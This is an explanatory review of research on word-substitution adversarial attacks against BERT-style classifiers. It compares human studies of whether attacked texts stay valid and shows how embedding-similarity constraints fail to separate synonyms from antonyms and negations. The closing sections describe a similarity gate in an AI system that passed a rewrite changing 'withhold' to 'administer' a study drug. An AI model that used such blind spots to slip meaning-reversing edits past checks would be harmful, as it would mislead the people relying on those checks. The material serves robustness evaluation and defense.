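Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, examined TextFooler and GeneticAttack, a 2018 attack that uses a genetic algorithm to search for synonym swaps. They ran TextFooler against BERT on long film reviews (IMDB), short ones (Rotten Tomatoes) and Yelp reviews, and GeneticAttack against an older kind of neural network. For each pairing of attack and dataset, they sampled 100 successful texts, showed each beside its original with the differences highlighted, and asked ten crowd workers whether the changes "preserve the original meaning". Workers answered on a scale from 1 ("Strongly Disagree") to 5 ("Strongly Agree"), and the researchers proposed that a valid text should average at least 4.

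TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70. TextFooler's texts had all passed its constraints, so the workers were on average unsure about texts that had counted as successful attacks. Typically only about five of the ten workers chose the same answer.

One text in a random sample of TextFooler's output was originally a review praising "a story powerful enough to leave the screen sizzling with intrigue". The attack changes "powerful" to "pompous" and "intrigue" to "plots", and BERT's prediction switches from positive to negative. Most readers would probably also judge the altered review to be negative.

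Jin and colleagues reported a much better result for TextFooler in 2019. They asked two judges per text whether the new sentence was similar to the original (scored 1), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0), and the average on Rotten Tomatoes was 0.91. Morris and colleagues attribute the higher score to the word "similar". Two sentences that share nearly all their words look similar even when they mean different things, so Morris and colleagues asked about meaning directly. They report no scores for the same texts under both wordings, and the 2019 texts were built to fool a different model, so the size of the wording effect is unknown.

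The study's best-known grammar figure, that 38% of the changed texts contain new errors, comes from LanguageTool, a rule-based grammar checker. It found more errors than in the original in 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of GeneticAttack's. The 38% matches the average of TextFooler's rates on five datasets, which range from 20.1% on an entailment dataset to 61.2% on Yelp. Typical errors are "don't really want to knew" and "a grates, lanky flick", which few people would write. Workers asked to tell real Rotten Tomatoes sentences from altered ones were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

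### Thresholds that people would accept

Morris and colleagues then looked for thresholds that would match human judgement. They showed people pairs of words, asked whether replacing one with the other generally preserves the meaning of a sentence, and compared the answers with the cosine similarity of the word vectors. Based on this comparison, they set a minimum cosine similarity of 0.9 for each swapped word. With this limit, they ran the attack at five sentence-level thresholds, from 0.95 to 0.99, and had ten people rate each of 100 texts per threshold. They chose 0.98, where judges on average agreed that the meaning was preserved.

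The resulting attack, TFAdjusted, searches the same way as TextFooler but applies both thresholds and rejects any text in which LanguageTool finds a new error.

| Dataset | Meaning rating, TextFooler | Meaning rating, TFAdjusted | Attack success, TextFooler | Attack success, TFAdjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
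| SNLI | not rated | not rated | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MultiNLI | not rated | not rated | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The attack success rate fell by between 71 and 88 percentage points. Ratings rose to about 4, although Yelp stayed just below it.

Morris and colleagues' 0.98 is a similarity score from a version of BERT trained on entailment and similarity data, whereas TextFooler's cosine threshold of 0.878 applies to USE. They did not calibrate 0.98 for USE, so their study does not support using it as a USE threshold.

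The sentence threshold of 0.98 also blocks fewer attacks than its high value suggests. When the researchers dropped only the word limit, success rates rose back to between 52.9% and 87.1%, and on IMDB the attack succeeded more often than the original TextFooler. When they dropped the sentence encoder and kept the word limit, success rates rose only to between 22.9% and 45.0%. People did not rate the texts from these trials, so some of the regained successes may be valid. But the sentence threshold that people approved was combined with a strict word limit, so it can't be assumed to work without one.

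Loose constraints had also distorted comparisons between the attacks' search methods. Jin and colleagues reported higher success rates for TextFooler than for GeneticAttack, but TextFooler accepted replacement words at a similarity of 0.5, while GeneticAttack was stricter. When Morris and colleagues gave both searches the same constraints on Rotten Tomatoes, GeneticAttack's search succeeded slightly more often (12.0% against 10.6% under the strict settings), though it needed about 4,400 queries per text, compared with 27 for TextFooler's.

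### Judging one substitution at a time

In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) asked what share of successful attacks are valid. They attacked BERT with TextFooler, PWWS, BERT-Attack and BAE on Yelp reviews and on AG News, which contains news items sorted into four topics. They suspected that people skip the details when comparing two long, nearly identical documents, so they asked judges about single substitutions.

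For each attack, ten workers judged each of 100 word pairs without context, and five workers judged each of another 100 pairs inside an 11-word fragment. They rated whether the change preserves the meaning on a scale from 1 to 7, where 5 meant "Somewhat Agree".

| Attack | USE cosine threshold | Average rating, words alone | Average rating, in context | Rated above 5 in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
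| TextFooler | 0.878 | 3.88 | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | none | 3.83 | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 0.2 | 2.27 | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | 0.936 | 1.64 | 1.85 | 3% |

PWWS loses more than a point once people see the context, because WordNet often supplies a synonym for the wrong sense of the word.

Human judges also needed some calibration. In a trial run, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves meaning. Hauser and colleagues added a note explaining that both words fit "Today was a … day" but have different meanings. They also included test pairs, such as "sofa" and "couch", to screen out careless workers.

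### From substitutions to whole texts

An attack usually changes several words, so the researchers needed a way to get from single substitutions to whole texts. They called a text valid only if every substitution in it was acceptable. If q is the share of acceptable substitutions and p(i) is the share of successful attacks that change exactly i words, then

P(valid) ≈ Σᵢ p(i) · qⁱ.

For TextFooler, q is 0.24, so a text with one substitution has a 24% chance of being valid. The chance falls to 5.8% (0.24²) with two substitutions and 1.4% (0.24³) with three. An average AG News attack changes about ten words, and the chance that all ten substitutions are valid is less than one in a million.

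About 4% of TextFooler's successful attacks are valid when the results are added up over the attacks' actual lengths. The share is slightly lower for PWWS, under 2% for BERT-Attack and around 1% for BAE. The claim that 96% to 99% of successful attacks don't preserve meaning comes from these figures.

Nearly all of the 4% must come from attacks that changed only one or two words. These made up 26% of the successful texts in a larger run of TextFooler on Yelp. If half of them changed one word and half changed two, they contribute 0.13 × 0.24 + 0.13 × 0.058, or 3.9%. The other 74% can add at most one percentage point.

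The formula treats the substitutions in a text as independent. Hauser and colleagues concede that this is false and think it makes their estimate too high. People are probably less willing to accept several changes together than each one alone. The last substitution also tends to be milder than the rest, because most of the attacks pick the most similar text once the label flips. If three substitutions have acceptance chances of 10%, 10% and 52%, the average is 24%. Cubing that average gives a 1.4% chance that all three pass, but multiplying the actual chances gives only 0.5%.

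This second argument can also support the opposite conclusion. A text with a single substitution contains only the mild last one, so in the example its chance of being valid would be 52%, not 24%. Such texts account for most of the 4%.

Differences between texts also push the estimate up. If 48% of substitutions were acceptable in half of all texts and none were in the other half, the average would still be 24%, but three substitutions would all be acceptable in 5.5% of texts, four times the formula's figure. With only 100 substitutions per attack, q has a standard error of about four percentage points. The true share of valid texts could therefore be a few times higher than 4%, or lower, but valid texts would almost certainly still be a small minority under the same rule.

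The rule itself matters more than any of these corrections. A review with nine good substitutions and one clumsy one counts as invalid, even if the reviewer's opinion is still unmistakable. That standard is reasonable if an attack is supposed to preserve meaning, but too strict if it only has to preserve the label.

### High scores and low ratings

BAE has the highest USE threshold of the four attacks and by far the worst human ratings. Like BERT-Attack, it takes replacements from a language model that proposes words to fill a gap, and a word can fit the gap perfectly while changing the sentence's meaning. The strict threshold lowers BAE's success rate, which is 14.27% on AG News against 79.43% for BERT-Attack, but it doesn't improve the texts that pass it.

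Even so, USE scores carry some information. When Hauser and colleagues pooled the 400 substitutions that people had seen in context, the share of acceptable ones rose with both the USE score and word similarity. These two measures overlap, and the study doesn't separate their effects. A score can be higher on average for good substitutions and still filter poorly when nearly all of an attack's candidates are bad, because the few bad ones with high scores will make up most of what passes. Chiang and Lee later tested directly how well such constraints catch bad replacements and called them "highly insufficient".

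Hauser and colleagues next required every replacement to have a word-vector similarity of at least 0.5 with the original word, using the same kind of vectors as TextFooler.

| Attack | AG News, before | AG News, with the limit | Yelp, before | Yelp, with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | 64.95% | 16.38% | 92.23% | 33.26% |
| BERT-Attack | 79.43% | 20.72% | 93.47% | 49.53% |
| BAE | 14.27% | 0.32% | 31.50% | 0.41% |

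The limit is lenient, since TextFooler already applies it and people still rejected three-quarters of TextFooler's substitutions. Yet applying it to the other attacks removes most of their successes on AG News, so most of those successes relied on at least one word that wasn't even loosely a synonym.

### Small steps that add up

TextFooler's USE constraint lowered the attack's success rate only slightly, from 88.79% to 84.99% on AG News and from 91.40% to 90.47% on Yelp reviews.

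The final text can fall below the 0.878 threshold because each substitution is compared with the current text instead of the original, which lets the text drift further with every swap. If each swap turns the text's vector in a new direction, the cosine similarities multiply. Ten substitutions at 0.966 each would all pass, but the final text's similarity to the original would be 0.966¹⁰ = 0.71. At 0.945 per swap, the result is 0.57, which matches the average similarity of TextFooler's news items in the 2019 experiments, so drift alone could explain that average.

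Hauser and colleagues kept the threshold at 0.878 but compared every version with the original text. TextFooler's success rate fell from 84.99% to 24.95% on AG News and from 90.47% to 49.22% on Yelp. Raising the limits to 0.8 for words and 0.90 for USE lowered the rates to 7.51% on AG News and 11.09% on Yelp.

The flaw is already in the 2019 paper's pseudo-code, so it did not originate in TextAttack's reimplementation, which these experiments used. TextAttack reproduces the flaw with a setting that switches off comparison against the original text.

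Comments in TextAttack's code describe two differences between the 2019 paper and the released program. The paper gives a minimum word similarity of 0.7, but the program used 0.5. The program also left out the division by π when it converted angles to similarities, which is why the threshold is 0.841 (1 − 0.5/π). TextAttack also skips the USE check for texts shorter than 15 words. The entailment sentences in the 2019 experiments averaged 8 to 11 words, so the constraint would seldom run on texts like those.

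### 378 people and nine attacks

*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) reports a much larger survey, of 378 adults, about half of them recruited through a paid research platform. Nine word-level attacks produced the pool of 3,168 altered texts, all of them film or Yelp reviews of at most 50 words that had fooled DistilBERT.

The researchers called an altered text valid if people gave it the original's label, and natural if people didn't suspect that a computer had altered it. To test both properties, they showed each participant five altered and five unaltered texts, mixed together and without their counterparts. Participants later compared four more altered texts with their originals and rated whether each kept the meaning, from 1 ("No") to 4 ("Yes").

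| Attack | Given the original's label | Judged computer-altered | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.58 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.70 |
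| All altered texts | 71.9% | 60.3% | 2.11 |
| Unaltered texts | 88.8% | 21.4% | – |

In tests of validity, people labelled texts from four of the nine attacks, including TextFooler, about as accurately as unaltered reviews. The drop in accuracy was statistically significant for the other five, and people did little better than chance on texts from BAE and CLARE.

People also mislabelled 11% of the unaltered texts, so the attacks don't account for the whole 28% of mismatches. The attacks would produce that figure if they reversed the sentiment of about 22% of texts and left the rest unchanged, or if they made about 44% so muddled that people had to guess. The survey can't distinguish these cases because it collected roughly 1,900 labels from a pool of more than 3,000 altered texts, so few texts were labelled by enough people to tell a clear reversal from confusion.

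Every attack did badly on naturalness. People suspected 60% of altered texts, nearly three times the rate for unaltered ones, and they could pick out 52% of the changed words when told how many there were. BAE and CLARE were among the attacks that raised the least suspicion, even though they changed the label most often. Both use a language model to choose words that suit the context, which makes the sentences smoother but changes their meaning, so a constraint on fluency would do little to stop them.

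The grammar results may be reported backwards. Dyrmishi and colleagues report that people saw grammar errors in 38.9% of altered texts. They also report three odd findings: texts with errors looked less computer-altered than texts without, people noticed fewer errors when more words had changed, and CLARE's texts contained the most errors but the fewest new ones. But they asked participants whether the text "respect[s] grammar rules". If the percentages count people who answered yes, these findings make sense, and 38.9% is the share of altered texts that people considered grammatical. Bad grammar would then make a text look suspicious, contrary to the paper's conclusion.

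### Why the estimates differ so much

All the studies examined TextFooler, so its results can be compared across questions. The last column converts each average rating to a scale from 0 (the worst possible answer) to 1 (the best).

| Study | What people judged | Average rating | On a 0–1 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | whether the new sentence is similar | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Morris and colleagues | whether highlighted changes preserve the passage's meaning | 3.28 of 5 | 0.57 |
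| Hauser and colleagues | whether one substitution preserves a fragment's meaning | 3.47 of 7 | 0.41 |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | whether the text preserves the original's meaning | 2.47 of 4 | 0.49 |

The scales aren't strictly interchangeable, but the three later studies have fairly similar results. Whenever researchers ask about meaning, people give TextFooler a middling rating. The 4% figure comes from then counting only substitutions rated above 5 and requiring every substitution in a text to pass.

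Altered texts do much better when people are asked to label them. In the 2019 study, people's labels for original and altered Rotten Tomatoes sentences agreed 92% of the time, not far from the 85.9% in the 2023 survey. Meng and Wattenhofer, who co-authored Hauser's paper a year later, found something similar in *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020). They asked people to classify whole IMDB reviews altered by their own attack, and accuracy was only 2% lower than on the originals. A long review expresses its opinion many times, so readers can still recognize it after several bad substitutions.

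The 2023 survey also gives a reason not to apply Hauser's formula to labels. The formula implies that each extra substitution lowers the chance of a valid text. Ratings of meaning did fall as more words changed, but Dyrmishi and colleagues found no correlation between the share of words changed and people's ability to give the original label.

However, they sampled texts evenly from 5% to 40% of words changed, unlike an attack's normal output, so heavily altered texts may be over-represented. They also studied only sentiment, where a text's meaning can shift somewhat without changing its label. Jin and colleagues' judges agreed on the label less often for entailment (85%) than for film reviews.

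### Is BERT robust?

Hauser and colleagues conclude that BERT is "a lot more robust than research on attacks suggests". Their evidence for this comparison is strong. Fixing the drift flaw and modestly raising two thresholds cut TextFooler's success rate on AG News from about 85% to under 8%, and Morris and colleagues found a similar drop with a different encoder. An attack success rate of 90% does not mean that BERT misclassifies 90% of faithful paraphrases.

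The title *BERT is Robust!* goes further than the evidence, because an invalid example can still expose an error if the model's answer is wrong for the changed text. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models*, a 2021 survey, contrasts attacks that assume the correct label stays the same with research that deliberately makes small edits to change it, where a good model should change its answer. When "powerful" becomes "pompous", BERT's new answer is defensible, so the attack has not exposed an error. But if an attack changes "coach" to "bus" in a football report and BERT classifies the report as business, the substitution changes the meaning and fails Hauser's test, yet the classifier is still wrong because the report is about sport.

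Such cases may be common. Hauser and colleagues did not ask their judges about labels, and one of their two datasets is labeled by topic, which can stay clear even after heavy changes to a text. In the 2023 survey, every TextFooler text had fooled the classifier, but people gave 86% of them the same label as the original. By that measure, most of TextFooler's successes on short reviews are real classifier errors.

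Whether those errors matter is a separate dispute. Hauser and colleagues point out that attacks favour words that are rare in the model's training data. On AG News, the median word that TextFooler removed occurred 736 times in the training data, and the median word it inserted occurred 18 times. When they retrained BERT on texts with randomly chosen neighbouring words swapped in, TextFooler's success rate on Yelp fell from 90.47% to 29.79%, while accuracy on ordinary reviews barely changed. Much of the weakness therefore came from too little exposure to unusual words, which is easy to fix. It can still do harm in an unprotected model, because a spam message can be awkwardly written and still get past the filter and be understood.

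*Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, a 2019 survey, accepts visibly faulty texts only as training material to make a model more robust. Even that use is doubtful for TextFooler's texts. Morris and colleagues retrained BERT on 7,382 of them and found no significant gain in robustness and a slight loss of accuracy. Retraining on 825 texts from the stricter attack didn't improve robustness either, but it didn't reduce accuracy.

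A low success rate under strict constraints doesn't prove robustness either, because it measures only what one search found among single-word replacements. Some of the successful attacks are hard to dismiss. For example, the stricter attack changed "film" to "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd", and BERT's prediction went from negative to positive. Hauser and colleagues also object that the strict thresholds of 0.9 and 0.98 reject many substitutions that people accept.

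Single-word replacement may leave little room for good attacks of any kind. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), people who tried to write valid examples by hand, under explicit rules, did no better than the algorithms at fooling the model or preserving meaning, though they needed far fewer attempts.

The best evidence against calling models of this generation robust comes from texts that people had checked first. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) combined 14 methods, from typos and synonym swaps to sentences written by people, across five language tasks. At least four out of five human judges chose the original label for only about 10% of the generated texts, which supports Hauser's low opinion of automatic attacks. Yet on the benchmark built after this filtering, ELECTRA, a successor to BERT, averaged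 41.69, compared with 93.16 on the ordinary version of the tasks. This shows that serious errors remain after people have removed the invalid examples, but it doesn't estimate how often ELECTRA fails in normal use, because the benchmark kept automatically generated texts only if they fooled several models.

All three human studies attacked BERT or models of similar age and size, so their percentages don't carry over to current language models. But the incentive they criticised still exists. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (Lewoniewski, Stolarski and colleagues, 2024) describes an entry to a competition that ranked attacks by the product of three numbers: whether the classifier changed its answer, the BLEURT similarity, and the share of characters left intact. The team let BERT-Attack consider twice as many replacement words and accept less likely ones. The attack's success rate against a BERT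 classifier for propaganda rose from 69% to 80%, while the average BLEURT score fell only from 0.68 to 0.67. The combined score rose from 0.43 to 0.49, although Lewoniewski and colleagues acknowledge that the extra replacement words were less closely related to the original meaning.

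## A controlled test with synonyms, antonyms and random words

Hauser and colleagues' judges rejected most of the single substitutions they saw, including those that had passed a similarity constraint. Their ratings don't show whether the attacks had proposed too few good words or the constraints had let too many bad ones through. Chiang and Lee studied both steps in a 2022 preprint, revised in 2023. They used the WordNet dictionary, instead of human judges, to sort replacement words by their relation to the original word. Then they measured how well the usual constraints separate these kinds of words.

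### What the constraint has to filter

The test began with the 26,600 word swaps that PWWS had made to fool BERT on 4,140 news items. Of the replacements, 20.2% matched the sense of the original word, 75.4% were synonyms of some other sense, and 3.8% were inflected or derived forms of the same word. In "I highly recommend it", for example, "commend" would be a faithful replacement, but WordNet also lists "urge", which belongs to the sense of pushing for something. In one of its actual outputs, PWWS changed "around the world" to "around the cosmos".

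The appendix gives a lower share of right-sense synonyms, 16.2%, for what appear to be the same 26,600 words. It gives shares between 15.7% and 16.8% for three other victim models. By either count, wrong-sense synonyms outnumber right-sense ones by about four to one.

Other attacks take their candidates from word vectors or from a language model. Chiang and Lee built lists of 30 candidates for each word that TextFooler had changed in its attacks on BERT, and counted how many words of each kind the lists contained.

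| Source of the 30 candidates | Right-sense synonyms | Wrong-sense synonyms | Antonyms | Inflected or derived forms | Other words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's word vectors | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| BERT, original word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT, original word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

At best, there is one synonym with the right sense for every four or five lists. For "sets" in the headline "Second Private Team Sets Launch Date", the word vectors produced "establishes", but also "gambling" and "toys".

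With so few good candidates, even a very accurate constraint could pass more bad candidates than good ones. If it accepted every right-sense synonym and only 1% of everything else, it would pass 0.30 bad candidates for every 0.22 good ones on the word-vector lists.

WordNet is a strict standard, though. It doesn't list "great" as a synonym of "good", as Chiang, Chuang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Revealing the Blind Spot of Sentence Encoder Evaluation by HEROS*. In TextFooler's attacks on BERT, synonyms for the right sense of the word made up 0.8% of the swaps, and synonyms and inflected forms of every kind made up about 9%. Hauser's judges, however, accepted 24% of TextFooler's swaps in context. The samples differ, but if both figures are roughly right, at least 15% of the swaps were acceptable words that WordNet doesn't connect with the original. The candidate lists are therefore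 poor, but not as poor as the table suggests.

### Why a stricter word limit favours bad grammar

The word-level constraint sets a minimum cosine similarity between the vectors of the original word and its replacement. Using the same vectors as TextFooler, Chiang and Lee tested how well such a minimum separates synonyms that match the original word's sense from each of the other kinds of replacement.

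The test measured the constraint's precision and recall. Precision is the share of accepted words that are right-sense synonyms, and recall is the share of right-sense synonyms that the constraint accepts. A higher threshold usually raises precision and lowers recall. The area under the precision-recall curve is 1 if the constraint perfectly separates right-sense synonyms from the other words. Random guessing would score 0.5 if half the words were right-sense synonyms.

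| Right-sense synonyms against | Area under the precision-recall curve |
|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.980 |
| Random rare words | 0.919 |
| Random common words | 0.900 |
| Wrong-sense synonyms | 0.627 |
| Inflected or derived forms | 0.433 |

The near-perfect result for antonyms is unsurprising, because the makers of these vectors deliberately pushed antonyms apart. But the vectors can't rule out a synonym that has the wrong sense for its context, because each word has the same vector in every sentence. The similarity between "recommend" and "urge", for example, is the same in a film review as in travel advice.

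The score of 0.433 suggests that inflected forms tend to be closer to the original word than its true synonyms are. Suppose "market" has a cosine of 0.75 with "marketplace" and 0.92 with "marketed". A minimum cosine of 0.7 would accept both words, but a minimum of 0.9 would accept only "marketed". The score alone is weak evidence, because guessing would also score below 0.5 if the inflected forms outnumbered the synonyms.

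The output of TFAdjusted, a stricter version of TextFooler with a word-similarity threshold of 0.9, supports the explanation. In attacks on BERT, inflected and derived forms made up 5% of TextFooler's swaps and 43% of TFAdjusted's, which included phrases such as "world oil marketed". The share of synonyms with the right sense also rose, but only from 0.8% to 4.3%.

LanguageTool, the grammar checker in TFAdjusted, should have blocked that text. Chiang and Lee tested the checker on 1,039 news items in which it had found no errors. They changed an average of 4.37 verbs per item to an incorrect form, and LanguageTool then detected an average of 0.97 errors per item. It detected none in an item that began "IBM to hires even more new workers".

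Most of these swaps aren't false acceptances, since a reader can still tell what "world oil marketed" means. That fits the human ratings of TFAdjusted's texts, which were about 4 out of 5 for meaning. But an attack should also produce natural sentences, and here a tighter similarity limit makes that harder.

### Swapping one to ten words

To test the sentence-level constraint, Chiang and Lee took the news items that TextFooler had altered and undid its changes. They then replaced between one and ten of the same words in random order, using only one of six kinds of replacement each time: right-sense synonyms, wrong-sense synonyms, inflected or derived forms, antonyms, random common words or random rare words. After each swap, they computed the USE cosine between the original and the new text within a 15-word window around the latest change.

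The scores fell only a little as the number of swaps rose. Even when the replacements were random common words, the average score was roughly 0.80 or more, which would pass the 0.7 thresholds in CLARE and BERT-Attack. TextFooler's threshold of 0.878 would block a text that scored 0.80, so the constraint has some effect on random words when it is set that high.

It has much less effect on antonyms, whose average score stayed close to that of synonyms throughout. The two kinds of synonym scored about the same, and inflected forms scored highest. Scores also varied widely around these averages. After one swap and after eight, the distributions for the different kinds overlapped so much that no threshold could separate good replacements from bad ones.

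This test complements Morris's search for high-scoring reversals, which showed that USE can be fooled. Chiang and Lee picked their replacements at random and found that fooling USE takes hardly any searching.

When they compared whole texts instead of 15-word windows, the scores rose considerably, and the kinds of replacement remained hard to tell apart.

### Why one changed word moves the score so little

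A simple model explains the effect of length. Suppose an encoder gives each word a vector of length 1, at right angles to the vectors of all other words, and represents a text of n words by their average. That average has length 1/√n. If an attack replaces k words with unrelated ones, the two texts still share n − k vectors, and the dot product of their averages is (n − k)/n². Dividing by the two lengths gives

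cosine = ((n − k)/n²) / (1/n) = 1 − k/n.

Replacing one word in 10 gives a cosine of 0.90, and replacing one in 40 gives 0.975, whatever the new word means. At TextFooler's threshold of 0.878, an attack could replace four words in a 40-word text with any other words. A 15-word window is stricter, because one changed word lowers the score to 0.93 and two lower it to 0.87, just under the threshold. The smaller effect of each change in a longer text would explain why Chiang and Lee's scores rose when they used whole texts, which averaged about 39 words.

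Adding a word lowers the cosine even less than replacing one, because all the original words remain. Adding one word to an n-word text gives a cosine of √(n/(n + 1)), which is 0.95 for a 10-word text and 0.99 for a 40-word text, even when the added word is "not", which can reverse the meaning.

Meaning comes in when the old and new words aren't at right angles. If each pair has a cosine of s, the formula becomes

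cosine = 1 − k(1 − s)/n.

The drop now depends on s, which tends to be large for opposites such as "good" and "bad" because they appear in similar sentences. In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) attribute encoders' insensitivity to negation and antonyms to training that infers a word's meaning from its neighbours. As a made-up example, if "good" has a cosine of 0.7 with "bad" and 0.5 with "decent", then in a 10-word review, replacing "good" with "bad" reverses the meaning but scores 0.97, while replacing it with "decent" preserves the meaning but scores 0.95.

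Real encoders differ from the model. The vectors of unrelated words usually point in somewhat similar directions, which raises every score. In modern encoders, each word's vector also depends on the surrounding words, so a single "not" can in principle change the vector of every word in the sentence. Whether it does depends on the encoder's training objective.

Plain averages of word vectors come closest to the model. Chiang and colleagues included one in their 2023 comparison, using GloVe, an older set with one fixed vector per word. Adding or removing a negation barely changed its score, and far less than replacing one word with a synonym did. The model predicts a similar pattern. For sentences of about 14 words, the average in their test, adding one word should give a cosine of 0.97 and replacing one with an unrelated word should give 0.93.

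SONAR, a newer multilingual sentence encoder from 2023, can show the same pattern. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields*, Kersting, Castelli and colleagues (2026) used it to compare two small edits to a 44-word sentence about grants for Fulbright scholars, which begins by saying that additional funding "may be available". Changing the phrase to "may very well be available" gave a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original, while "may not be available" gave 0.98, so no threshold could accept the harmless edit and block the negation.

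This example is a single pair, picked to illustrate a known problem. The higher score for the negation may also have little to do with its meaning, because "not" adds only one word and "very well" adds two. The simple model ranks the two edits the same way, with 0.978 for the harmless edit and 0.989 for the negation. The reason for the ranking doesn't matter for a constraint, but the example can't show that SONAR ignores the word "not".

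### Training data matters more than general quality

Chiang and Lee repeated their swap test with four encoders newer than USE. Two of them, small models trained on human ratings of sentence similarity, separated antonyms from synonyms better than USE did. At least one of these two still did poorly at separating synonyms that fit the word's meaning in the sentence from synonyms that don't. The A2T attack uses that encoder as its constraint, although the site that hosts the encoder now marks it as outdated because of its low quality.

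The other two, all-MiniLM-L12-v2 and all-mpnet-base-v2, did about as badly as USE, although they had much better reputations. The second was the best general-purpose encoder in a widely used library at the time.

The 2023 follow-up by Chiang and colleagues suggests why. They took 1,000 sentences from Reddit and replaced one verb or adjective in each with synonyms and antonyms chosen by hand to fit the context. The manual selection took 72 hours and avoided replacements based on the wrong sense of the word. They also made versions with a typing error, a random word proposed by BERT, and two kinds of negation. They compared 60 encoders on these pairs, adjusting each encoder's scores for the similarity it gives to random sentences.

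Encoders trained only to match questions with answers gave negated sentences high similarity scores. This fits their purpose, because "the museum is open on Mondays" and "the museum is not open on Mondays" both answer the same question. Encoders trained on paraphrases and entailment data gave much lower scores for negation and antonyms, except for one very small model. Entailment data contains many contradictory sentence pairs, and training pushes the vectors of the two sentences apart.

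A third group of encoders was trained on every available dataset, 1.17 billion pairs in all, and was again insensitive to negation. Most of them gave a negated sentence a higher similarity score than one with a synonym. Entailment pairs made up only 0.24% of their training data. The two well-regarded encoders in the 2022 test were trained on about a billion pairs each, so they probably failed for the same reason.

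Standard benchmarks don't show the difference. A large RoBERTa encoder from the third group averaged 81.07 on similarity benchmarks and a smaller paraphrase encoder averaged 81.12, but only the RoBERTa encoder gave negated sentences very high scores. Someone who picks a constraint by its benchmark score could therefore get either behaviour.

### What newer tests found

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 confirm that similarity scores stay high after small edits, but they also show that encoders can detect opposites to some extent. In *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era*, Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues (2025) measured the angle between the embeddings of a sentence and its altered versions for two sentence encoders, SBERT and SimCSE, and five large language models. The language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the test sentences around 1,200 words from WordNet.

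| Average angle in degrees | Synonym | Antonym | Negation | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT | 18.1 | 27.2 | 38.5 | 42.6 |
| SimCSE | 9.4 | 21.0 | 26.8 | 26.2 |
| LLaMA3 | 12.4 | 17.0 | 21.8 | 27.2 |
| LLaMA2 | 12.9 | 16.8 | 22.8 | 26.4 |
| Mistral | 11.2 | 14.9 | 19.7 | 25.9 |
| OLMo | 13.8 | 18.7 | 24.5 | 31.2 |
| OpenELM | 8.6 | 9.9 | 13.0 | 20.1 |

In all seven models, the antonym version is further from the original than the synonym version, and the negated version is further still. But the angles are small. The average angle after negation corresponds to a cosine of 0.93 for LLaMA3 and 0.97 for OpenELM. Mahajan and colleagues suggest that the many shared words outweigh the one that differs.

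The last column shows why a threshold is hard to set. In every model, paraphrases were on average further from the original than sentences with an antonym, and in every model except SimCSE they were also further than negated sentences. A threshold loose enough for the average paraphrase would also accept the average antonym swap. A threshold strict enough to block antonyms would allow little more than synonym swaps, and even their scores would overlap with those of antonym swaps if the spread is as wide as Chiang and Lee found.

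Truong and colleagues give an example from all-mpnet-base-v2, the well-regarded encoder in Chiang and Lee's test. The encoder gives "Global warming is a hoax" a similarity score of 0.81 with "Global warming is real", but gives "There is no doubt that global warming is real" only 0.78. After they retrained the encoder on negated and hedged sentences, the "no doubt" sentence scored higher than the "hoax" sentence.

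The best evidence on dilution comes from *ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026), which extends Li and colleagues' *Sentence Smith* to other languages and longer texts. Michail and colleagues altered English texts, for instance by changing "The doctor believes the treatment works" to "The doctor doesn't believe the treatment works", and checked whether an encoder placed a translation of the original closer to the original or to the altered version.

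They still altered only one sentence in longer texts. From single sentences to paragraphs, accuracy fell by an average of 15.4% in a collection covering 61 languages and by 16.0% in another covering 275. A translation never matches its source exactly, and in a long text that mismatch can easily outweigh the effect of one altered sentence. A uniform rise in scores with length wouldn't explain the drop, because it would leave their order unchanged.

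Negation was the easiest of their four kinds of edit for encoders to handle, ahead of antonyms, swapped roles and more general words. In Li and colleagues' 2025 English test, negation and antonyms had been about equally hard. Many encoders can often rank a negated sentence correctly even though they give it a high score, so the usual claim that they can't handle "not" is too broad.

### Shared words and shared meaning

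Frias (2026) separated the effect of shared words from the effect of meaning in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*. People tend to reverse a statement by changing a word or two, but restate it by changing most of the words. In a typical case from Li and colleagues' data, "But you need to get somebody like Warren to do it" is much closer in wording to "But you don't need to get somebody like Warren to do it" than to its paraphrase, "You should find someone similar to Warren to handle it".

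Frias first examined a check in a working AI system. The check compares a rewritten instruction with the original and raises an alarm if their cosine similarity falls below 0.60. It raised no alarm for any of the 56 rewrites that changed the meaning or the 15 that preserved it. One rewrite that changed the meaning replaced "withhold the study drug" with "administer the study drug" for patients with chest tightness, and it scored 0.9608.

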